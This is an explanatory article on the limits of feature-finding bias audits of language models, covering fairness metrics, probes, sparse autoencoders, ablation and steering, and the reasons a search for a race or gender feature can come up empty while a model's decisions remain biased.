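# Limits of bias audits: what it means when a search inside a language model finds no bias feature

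## What does an audit look for inside a language model?

A bias audit of a language model checks whether the model treats people differently because of race, gender or another characteristic that should not matter. Most bias audits are behavioural, meaning the auditor gives the model texts and compares its outputs for different groups. A feature-finding audit instead examines the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers can read some of the information in these lists and alter it while the model runs, so an auditor can search them for whatever causes unequal treatment.

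Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. Given a CV and a job advertisement, the model answers yes or no to an interview. An auditor with full access to the model searches its internals for a feature that represents race or gender and affects the answer, but finds none, which is called a null result. The company then asks the auditor to certify the model as unbiased. Whether the auditor should do so depends on how the feature they searched for relates to the answers applicants get.

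### Bias as a property of decisions

A screening model takes in a CV and returns a decision. The model is biased if its decisions differ depending on a protected attribute, such as race, gender or disability, in a way that the chosen fairness standard rules out. The measured size of that difference is the disparity. Because this definition covers only the model's decisions, two models that give the same decision for every CV are equally biased, even if they work differently inside.

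One way to measure it is to compare selection rates. Write r for the share of a group's applicants whom the model selects. Then, for groups A and B:

gap = r(A) − r(B)

ratio = r(B) / r(A)

If the model invites 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, the gap is 5 percentage points and the selection-rate ratio is 0.75. Similar gaps can produce very different ratios when the overall invitation rates differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo invited candidates with distinctively White names at a rate 2.12 percentage points higher than candidates with distinctively Black names. The model answered yes to 91% of profiles, so the ratio was about 0.98. The human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 field experiment had a slightly larger gap, about 3.2 points, but they called back so few people that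 White names drew 50% more callbacks, a ratio of about 0.67. When a model gives a rating instead of a yes or no, the ratio also depends on the cut-off, so *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports it at several hiring thresholds.

The other common measure is the counterfactual test. The auditor takes one CV, changes only the protected attribute (usually through the name), runs the model on both versions and counts the decisions that change. Among n pairs, let b be the number in which only the version from group A gets a yes, and c the number in which only the version from group B does:

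flip rate = (b + c) / n

gap = (b − c) / n

Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 such pairs through each of fourteen models. For GPT-5.4-mini, b was 871 (White name only) and c was 904 (Black name only). The gap is −0.14 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the flip rate is 7.4%. Changes in the two directions almost cancel, so a comparison of group averages misses them. Some of these flips may have little to do with race, since swapping one White name for another might also change a borderline decision. A careful test would run that comparison too. Confirming that the model registers the change also helps. The 2024 hiring audit had the model state each applicant's race and gender from the altered files, and the answers closely matched what the auditors intended.

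Which of these numbers counts as bias depends on a standard that the numbers do not supply. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define group fairness as approximate equality of some statistic M across groups:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

Here G and G′ are two groups and ε is the largest difference the standard allows. M can be the selection rate, the accuracy or the false positive rate, and Gallegos and colleagues call the choice "subjective and contextual". Individual fairness instead requires that people who are similar for the purposes of the task get similar outcomes. GPT-5.4-mini does well on the group standard if M is the interview rate, but its flips are a problem under the individual standard.

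The choice of fairness standard can change an audit's verdict, so an audit that doesn't name its standard leaves unclear what it tested for. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) pooled hiring decisions from 20 instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions and human preferences). The models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. All three differences violate a rule of identical treatment, but only the last violates a rule that allows some preference for historically disadvantaged groups.

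### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that point in the text. GPT-2 Small, a very small model by present standards, has 12 layers, and each activation has 768 numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer reads this list and adds to it. An activation late in the model is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the earlier layers added. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position. Because the contributions add up, an auditor can ask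 what one component contributed.

Race or gender usually has no fixed place in the list, because a single number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers look for directions instead. If an activation of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, a direction is a line through that space, and the point's position along the line is its projection. In two dimensions, for example, the projection of the activation (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If that direction tracks gender, then 2.6 measures gender in the model's activation for this text.

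The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts this way. In its strong form, every concept has a direction, while in its weak form only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form, list counterexamples, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. They use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour associated with it. In practice, though, most searches for a feature are searches for a direction.

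### Four search tools

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. The auditor runs the model on many CVs whose authors' gender is known, records the activations h at some layer, and fits

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where W is a set of weights, b is a constant and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts gender well on CVs it has not seen, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, and W supplies a direction. High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy: 95% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones would leave a selectivity of 40 points. Such directions have already served in real audits, and *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies them to gender,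 age and first language in automatic graders of speaking tests.

The difference of group means needs no classifier. The auditor averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

v = mean(h for group A) − mean(h for group B)

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found race and gender directions this way. They computed the two means at every layer using short synthetic scenarios that called for a decision about a person, divided each coordinate of the difference by its typical spread, and scaled the result to length one. They then tried these directions on 111 real CVs from the information technology sector, a quite different kind of text. The method also works for concepts other than protected attributes. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, built a direction for expertise by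 contrasting sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with beginners' statements, and then tested whether race or gender shifts a person's position along it.

Both of these tools require the auditor to name the concept in advance and to supply labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, or latent, is a direction, and the SAE assigns it a strength z. Training minimises

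‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the dictionary. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of h. The second penalises the total strength of the latents in use, so that most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. With a dictionary eight times as wide as the activation, GPT-2 Small's 768 numbers would give 6,144 latents, of which a few dozen might be active on any one token. The latents arrive without names. A person or another model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a label, perhaps "women's colleges". The auditor can then search the labels, or look for latents whose strength differs between groups. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) starts from the other end: it takes a disparity in the outputs, links it to latents and tests the link by intervention.

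An auditor can also look for components instead of directions by giving each attention head a score meant to measure its part in the bias, then picking the highest-scoring heads. In *Bias A-head?* (2023), each head's output has a multiplier, the head mask, which is 1 when the head works normally and 0 when it contributes nothing. The score reflects how sensitive a bias measure is to that multiplier. A newer design uses the model's own answers. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, reproduced it on two models with questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines. A head's score is how strongly its output points along a reference direction, averaged over the answer's tokens. Alam took the 20 top-scoring heads for unfair answers, removed any that were also in the top 20 for fair ones, and was left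 with ten. It is unclear what such a score measures, since the choice of prompt alone explained 64% of its variance in Alam's test.

### Ablation and steering

The evidence so far is correlational, except for the interventions in some of these studies. To find out whether a direction affects the model's output, the auditor has to change the direction and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes it. For a direction u of length one, the edited activation is

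h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the small example, (3, 1) becomes (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08), whose projection on the direction is zero. The auditor removes an SAE latent by setting its strength to zero, and an attention head by setting its output to zero. Karvonen and Marks found that complete removal left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups instead. If the midpoint were 2.0, the activation in the example would become (2.64, 0.52), and every applicant's activation would have the same projection, midway between the groups. An intervention can also fail to take effect without any visible error. In one of Alam's early runs, the code that should have silenced the heads had become disconnected from the model, and the statistics looked just like a genuine null result. After that, Alam checked that the model's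 output had changed at all before interpreting a fairness score.

Steering strengthens or weakens a direction:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the push. When Fuentes and Mueller steered along their expertise direction, the hiring rate of Gemma-2-2B rose from 49.6% to 74.6% with a positive push and fell to 24.8% with a negative one. Llama-3-8B already hired 95.3% of candidates, so it had little room to rise, but a negative push took it down to 41.2%.

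Steering tests whether changing a direction can change a decision, though the change may be larger than any real CV would produce. Ablation tests whether the decision depends on that direction when the model runs as usual. Neither test is enough to show bias, because a direction may affect everyone's chances equally. An auditor needs to find a responsible direction, meaning one that causes a disparity, so that changing or removing it changes the gap between groups and not just the overall hiring rate.

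### Encoding, using and treating unfairly

Reports of feature-finding audits can conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the model encodes an attribute, that it uses the attribute in a decision, and that this use is unfair.

A model encodes gender if its activations contain information about gender. A good probe result or a clear difference of group means supports this claim. The claim is weak, because a model that reads a CV with the name "Emily" at the top will probably carry information about gender whether or not anything later depends on it. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) found that in GPT-2 Small and a small Llama 3.2 model, a probe relied on a limited set of neurons to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Silencing those neurons barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. This is a small study of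 small models, but it illustrates how the neurons that best reveal stereotypes to a probe need not be the ones that produce them. A null result at this level means that a particular probe could not read the attribute at the layers and on the texts the auditor tried. Barez and colleagues list the stronger conclusion, that the model does not encode the attribute, among the improper uses of probing.

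Showing that a model uses an attribute requires an intervention, because use is a causal claim. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership in a college alumni group, either at a historically Black institution such as Howard University or at a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race and gender directions, which they had derived from separate data and not from colleges. A college name signals prestige and region as well as race, but a race direction derived from unrelated texts would be unlikely to cut the gap if race played no part. A null result in this kind of test means that neutralising the direction left the decisions, or the disparity, unchanged. That counts against the direction as the sole cause, but it does not show that the model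 ignores the attribute. As Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another route through the model can preserve the behaviour.

Fuentes and Mueller call a model biased if race, gender or income, which have no bearing on competence, feed into its internal representation of a person's competence, whatever the output. In their hiring experiment, the signals that influence hiring differed across demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. They see the internal difference as a hidden fault that other prompts or further training might expose. Their worry is reasonable, and 111 CVs are probably too few to reveal a gap of one or two percentage points anyway. But their definition counts a model as biased even if these traits never change the answer an applicant gets. If bias is instead defined by a model's decisions, the internal difference is a warning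 and a reason to test more widely.

Judging a model unfair requires a measured disparity and a standard for which disparities are acceptable, and a search of activations can't supply the standard. Fuentes and Mueller treat the contrast between an adult and a child as a legitimate influence on perceived expertise, and the contrast between a man and a woman as an illegitimate one. The two could look alike inside the model, because the difference is a judgement about what ought to matter. A null result about unfairness can come only from the model's decisions, when the gap or the flip rate is too small to detect, or within the tolerance, on the inputs the auditor tried. Even that result may not hold for other inputs. Karvonen and Marks saw the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B go from 2 points to 11 when they added a real company's name, location and culture statement to the prompt. The auditor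 who searched the screening model and found no race or gender feature has a null result about encoding or, if the search included ablation, about use, but the certificate is about the model's decisions.

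## How can a model be biased without a bias feature?

The auditor searched the screening model for a feature that represents race or gender and affects the answer. A model can lack such a feature and still invite fewer women, because many different internal computations lead to the same decisions. Write h(x) for the activations a model computes from a CV x, and g for everything it then does with them. The gap is

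gap = average of g(h(x)) over group A − average of g(h(x)) over group B

This formula depends only on the end result, g(h(x)). A responsible direction exists in one possible arrangement of h and g, where the groups differ along a line and the later computation relies on that line.

Even a single fixed network rarely has only one correct internal explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different subnetworks reproduced the whole network's behaviour, and a single subnetwork could often be interpreted in several ways. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, but the result is a reason to doubt that a given behaviour must appear inside a model in one particular way. At least five arrangements can produce a disparity that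 a search for a race or gender direction would miss.

### Proxies

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a theoretical paper on fair classification, describes discrimination by redundant encoding, in which a decision rule has no explicit test for membership of a group but has another test that is equivalent in practice. Redlining is a well-known form, in which a business refuses to deal with a segment of the population, such as a neighbourhood, where the protected group is overrepresented. A rule can discriminate in this way even if nobody has recognised the encoding.

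What a search finds depends on how the model uses the proxy. The model may infer the protected attribute and act on the inference. Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that hiding an attribute does not stop machine learning from recreating it from the others. A search could then find a representation of the attribute, as seems to have been the case when Karvonen and Marks tested college names. But the model may also act on the proxy directly. A screener that marks down certain postcodes will invite fewer Black applicants if they are more likely to live there. It can do this without computing anything about race, in which case ablating a race direction would leave its decisions unchanged.

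An auditor could search for proxies instead, but would first have to decide what counts as one, and Tschantz shows that researchers who condemn proxy discrimination disagree about what it is. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) offers a definition based on the model's internals. It restricts the use of protected attributes and some strong predictors of them, and comes with a detection algorithm for models such as decision trees and logistic regression. The algorithm provably finds every violation of the definition, so a null result means there are none, but the model could still produce a disparity from weak predictors, which the definition doesn't cover.

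### Many small contributions

Suppose a screener checks each CV for 20 traits, none of which predicts job performance, and interviews anyone who has 10 or more. Applicants in group A have each trait with probability 0.6 and applicants in group B with probability 0.4, independently. For a group with probability p, the interview rate is

r(p) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 10, …, 20

This gives 87.2% for group A and 24.5% for group B, a gap of 62.8 points. Each trait alone predicts group membership weakly, with 60% accuracy, but all 20 together predict it with 81% accuracy.

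Now the auditor deletes one trait and keeps the cutoff at 10. The interview rates fall to 81.4% and 18.6%, but the gap stays exactly the same, at 62.8 points. Deleting a trait changes the outcome only for applicants who have that trait and exactly nine of the others. These applicants have ten traits and lack ten, and each such profile has probability 0.6¹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰ in both groups, so both rates fall by the same amount, about 5.9 percentage points. This is true for each of the 20 traits, so a search that deletes them one at a time finds no trait responsible for the gap.

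A slightly better test is to give one trait the same frequency, 50%, in both groups. This reduces the gap to 60.3 points. By this measure, each trait contributes about two and a half points, which an auditor could easily dismiss beside a gap of 63.

The auditor in this example should have used the difference of group means. If we treat the 20 traits as an activation of 20 ones and zeros, the difference of means is 0.2 in every position. An applicant's projection onto it is therefore proportional to the number of traits they have, which is the screener's score, so this method finds the score immediately. Spreading a bias over many traits, neurons or latents hides it from a search that examines them one at a time, but not necessarily from one that combines them.

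Removing the direction closes the gap between the groups, but only because the screener can no longer tell any applicant from another. Full ablation sets everyone's count to zero, so nobody gets an interview. Moving everyone to the midpoint between the groups, as Karvonen and Marks did with their models, sets every count to 10, so everybody gets one. The bias is entangled with the task because the direction that separates the groups is also the whole basis of the decision.

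Removing the direction loses nothing useful here, because the traits don't predict job performance. But the auditor can't learn this from the screener, because it depends on the job. If half the traits did predict performance, the direction would look the same and removing it would close the gap just as completely, but it would also discard useful information about applicants.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. They ranked SAE latents at four layers by how strongly each varied with race, and the top latents had no recognisable connection to race. Yet when they added the difference between the two groups' mean activations to the middle layers, almost all of 32 approvals for White names became denials at the highest strength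 they tried. They suggest that information about race is spread over many latents, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 latents was too small to isolate it.

The search failed in a similar way here, but this model showed almost no disparity for the direction to explain. It approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The strongest push was also 40 times the average difference between the groups, far more than changing a name would produce.

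Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, looked at components that act together on a measure of gender bias. One of their prompts is "The technician told the customer that she". The model can continue with a phrase that makes "she" the customer, which fits the stereotype, or the technician, which goes against it. They replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with the patterns those heads produce when the prompt has "he" instead, and recorded

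effect = (new ratio / original ratio) − 1

where the ratio is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one. In GPT-2 Small, changing two heads together often had a different effect from the sum of changing each alone. This matters for searches that score heads singly and keep the top of the list. When Yan and colleagues selected 40% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, the individually ranked set had an effect of 0.42 on a benchmark of occupational stereotypes, and a set chosen jointly had an effect of 2.75. In GPT-2 XL the two figures were close, 0.54 and 0.58, so the loss from ranking heads singly varies a great deal between models. Testing every combination is not practical. GPT-2 Medium, a small model, has 24,576 MLP neurons in their count, which already makes about 302 million pairs.

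Some bias is less dispersed. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) found that the computations behind demographic and gender bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 were often concentrated in a few layers. Removing the components it identified reduced biased outputs but also affected the models' ability to recognise names and judge whether sentences were grammatical. Even bias that is easy to locate can evidently depend on components that the model also uses for other tasks.

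### An ordinary feature with an unfair weight

A model can represent everything accurately and still treat people unfairly in how it combines the pieces. Suppose a screener computes

score = skill − w × (years of career break)

and women in the applicant pool average 1.5 years of career break, while men average 0.5. Between equally skilled groups, the women's average score is lower by w. A model with w = 0 and a model with w = 2 can have identical activations up to the point where the score is computed. An auditor who examines those activations will find a feature for career breaks in both models, correctly labelled and apparently harmless.

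Most of the evidence that a model's weighting of features can bias it comes from image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied models trained on data in which an irrelevant pattern, such as the background, usually accompanies the correct label. The models learned both the relevant and the irrelevant features, but the final layer could weight the irrelevant ones heavily, which led to poor predictions for minority groups. Retraining only the final layer matched or beat more elaborate remedies. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined a leading method for protecting the worst-off groups and found that its gains came largely from better weighting in the last layer rather than better features. Weighting probably doesn't explain the whole problem, though. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023),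 in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the remedy on medical data and found that retrained models could do better on the worst-off groups while remaining susceptible to spurious correlations.

Tripathy and Buckmann added 5,888 parameters to one late layer of Gemma-3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained them to deny applicants with Black names while leaving approvals for White names unchanged. Training on 500 pairs of applications was enough to produce a consistent bias on new ones. The fair and biased versions of the model compute the same activations before that layer, so no search of those activations could tell the two versions apart.

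SAEs are poorly suited to finding this kind of bias. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that their training objective covers the activations of one layer but not the computations that will use them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that directions in activation space interact with a network's mechanisms but are not the mechanisms. Ablation can still reveal the bias, since removing the career-break feature would close the gap in the example. But an auditor searching for gender-related labels would have no reason to remove that feature.

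### Encodings that are not single directions

A model can also encode group membership in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for applicants from group A, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for applicants from group B, with both pairs equally common in each group. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no linear probe can classify all four points correctly. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, so a later layer that computes something like this product can treat the groups very differently.

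Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that real models use features with more than one dimension. To rule out features that only look multi-dimensional, they call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active at the same time, as with different breeds of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Their method groups SAE latents that point in similar directions and tests the space each group spans for irreducibility.

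Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on which the days of the week and the months of the year sit in calendar order. By intervening on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they confirmed that these models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, so an auditor who finds and removes one direction leaves the other in place.

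In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues had thought the circle was continuous, with times of day lying between one day and the next. But clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and steering an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle changed the output in steps. The weekdays still take up two dimensions, so a search for one direction is still too narrow. The finding means that steering along a shape fitted to the data can put the model in states that ordinary text never produces.

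These calendar examples show that language models can store and use information non-linearly, but not that any model stores race or gender that way. Since the methods described earlier often find race and gender directions, non-linear encoding is probably a less common reason for a null result than proxies or dispersal.

### Bias that appears only in some contexts

Finally, a model may have the relevant feature, or the bias itself, only on some inputs. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B word-association tasks, such as pairing "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word about half the time. The base model did so in 64.1% of cases, and the version trained to follow human preferences did so in 91.4%. But when asked directly whether it agreed with such associations, the trained version almost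 always rejected them.

To see why, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from these tasks in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. Activations from the trained model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the base model did not push it strongly either way. When they replaced the activations with ones from a prompt plainly about race, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Their explanation is that the model's safeguards switch on only when it represents race. If that is right, an auditor who searched for a representation of race on these prompts would find less of it in the more biased model.

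This may not be racial bias. The trained 70B model made the negative pairing just as often (93.6%) when the prompt stated that the words were colours, but the rate dropped to 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words. The model may only have learned that the colour black has negative associations. The experiment still shows that a disparity in outputs can grow as the representation of race gets weaker.

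Ordinary differences in context, such as occupation or language, can also matter. Fuentes and Mueller found that some demographic differences in perceived expertise appear only for particular occupations and disappear when averaged across occupations. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons linked to bias in English are distributed across the layers much like those linked to bias in general, while those for Filipino follow the general pattern least. An auditor who searches the screening model using English CVs for office jobs learns little about how it handles CVs in Filipino for nursing jobs.

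### Defining bias by internal associations

All of this assumes that bias is a matter of outcomes. Some methods define it internally instead, in which case a biased model has an internal sign of bias by definition. BiasLens, which Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, is a clear example. It takes a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female". For each concept, it trains probes to separate sentences about the concept from random text, steers the model along the resulting directions, and records how the SAE latents in the final layer change. That change is the concept's vector C, and the bias score is

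S = |cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2)|

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equal to 1 when they point the same way. If "doctor" has a cosine of 0.60 with "male" and 0.45 with "female", the score is 0.15. No test set of applicants or patients is involved, which makes the method fast and lets it cover concepts for which no test set exists.

A BiasLens score can establish that a model relates a concept more closely to one group than to another, as far as the probes and the SAE capture those concepts. Whether the score also tracks bias in the model's decisions has to be tested. Gao, Wan and colleagues compared it with output measures on Yelp and IMDB reviews, using six concepts such as food and service, which are not protected attributes. Its rank correlation with one measure, the difference in how well the model classifies reviews that do and don't mention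 the concept, was 0.94 in two Gemma models and 0.71 in Llama 3.1 8B. With only six concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. In Llama, the score also had correlations of −0.94 and −0.71 with two standard fairness measures, although the output measures were inconsistent with one another there too.

Researchers compared internal and external measures of bias before the current generation of language models. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found no reliable relationship between a common measure of bias in word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that represent words) and disparities in the systems built on them. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), matched the words used in the two measurements. It found moderate to high correlations for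 working out whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation when both measures used the same dataset, but almost none when they used different ones (r² = 0.025). An internal score may therefore predict behaviour on a closely matched task, but an auditor can't assume it will.

The most direct recent test is Abdullah X (2026), *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, which asked eight recent models to rate the likely social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then to score candidates who differed only in surname for opportunities such as jobs and fellowships. Seven of the eight models linked elite surnames to high status significantly more than common ones. In five, the effect on decisions was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and across models the strength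 of the association did not predict the size of the effect (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the study measured associations by prompting the models, not from their activations. Still, strong associations can clearly exist without much effect on decisions.

The 20-trait screener has no concept of group A or group B, so there are no concept vectors to compare, but it still produces a gap of 63 points. Neither a low internal score nor a high one can establish whether a model treats people equally.

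With an outcome-based definition, an auditor can establish whether a disparity exists on the inputs tested, but not why it exists, and only for attributes the auditor thought to measure. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer and accepted only candidates with programming experience. Comparing outcomes by race or gender isn't designed to find a rule like that. An explanation of what the model responds to might reveal it, and the auditor could then measure how many suitable applicants it excludes.

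## Why do search methods miss directions that exist?

Suppose the screening model does have a responsible direction, meaning a single line in its activations that tracks gender and lowers women's chances of an interview. Any search method can miss it, but searches with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can fail at the most points, because the auditor looks through a dictionary of latents and their labels rather than the activations themselves.

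### Training text

An SAE learns only from the activations in its training set. Training can take hundreds of millions of tokens, so an auditor may well use an SAE that someone else trained on general web text.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published mostly negative results on SAEs, including a test of how the training text affects performance. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat version of the company's Gemma 2 model. The public SAEs for that version were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's own conversations. Training them further on conversations made individual latents better at detecting harmful requests, but closed only about half the gap to a linear probe on the raw activations. An SAE trained on web pages may likewise perform poorly on a CV followed by a question about whether to interview the applicant.

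### Rare and weak concepts

Even if the training text does contain the concept, the SAE may not give it a latent. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over all the tokens in the training text:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

As before, h is the activation, D the dictionary, z the strengths of the latents and λ the weight on sparsity. Suppose a concept appears on a share p of tokens, and on each one adds a vector of length a to the activation, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for the concept, the squared error on those tokens is higher by a². With a latent of strength z pointing the right way, the cost is instead

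(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Averaged over all tokens, the latent therefore saves

p(a − λ/2)², if a > λ/2

and nothing otherwise. A concept with a below λ/2 never earns a latent, however often it appears. Above that threshold, concepts compete for a limited number of latents. With λ = 1, a concept with a = 2 that appears on 1% of tokens saves 0.0225. One with a = 1 that appears on 0.1% of tokens saves 0.00025, ninety times less. The model's decisions don't enter the formula at all, so a concept that determines who gets an interview counts for no more than a punctuation mark of the same frequency and strength.

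Many newer SAEs limit the number of active latents directly instead of penalising their total strength, but frequent concepts still have the advantage. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times more common than others. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the correct average number of active latents. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the best design, TopK, recovered 43%. Unlike real concepts, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and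 still lack most of the concepts behind them.

### Dictionary size

A larger SAE has room for rarer concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse wherever that phrase appeared.

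Larger dictionaries create a different problem, however, because they tend to merge concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. This is sparser, but there is no longer a latent for blue. When they trained a second SAE on the latents of a large one, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. A large dictionary of the screening model might similarly have latents for "female nurse" and "male engineer" but none for gender. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic concepts and recommend trying several.

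### The unexplained part of the activation

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. The activation is

h = Dz + e

where e is the error, the part that the latents don't explain. A search through the latents does not cover e. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on real language models, one fully trained SAE reproduced 85% of the variance, which left 15% in e. A gender direction that accounts for 1% of the variance could lie entirely within that remainder.

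Smith and colleagues found that the SAE's reconstruction error contains useful information. They measured probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on harmful requests of a kind it had not seen in training. A probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower with the original dictionary and 0.04 lower with the one trained further on conversations. On requests like those in the training set, the drop was only about 0.002, so testing only on familiar requests would have made the reconstruction look almost complete.

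The SAE's error, e, also affects ablation. Researchers who ablate a latent often add e back afterwards so that the SAE's inaccuracy does not change the model's output. Any part of the gender direction that lies in e therefore survives the ablation.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary may capture a concept but spread it across several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation that splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. After such a split, no single latent represents punctuation in general, even if that is what the model's behaviour depends on. An auditor can often repair a split by grouping the related latents, if their labels make the relationship clear.

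Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that it follows from the sparsity penalty whenever one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" each add a vector of length one, at right angles to each other. Two separate latents would describe the word with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two vectors reconstructs the activation just as well with a strength of only √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that also represents "starts with S", while the "starts with S" latent stays off for that word.

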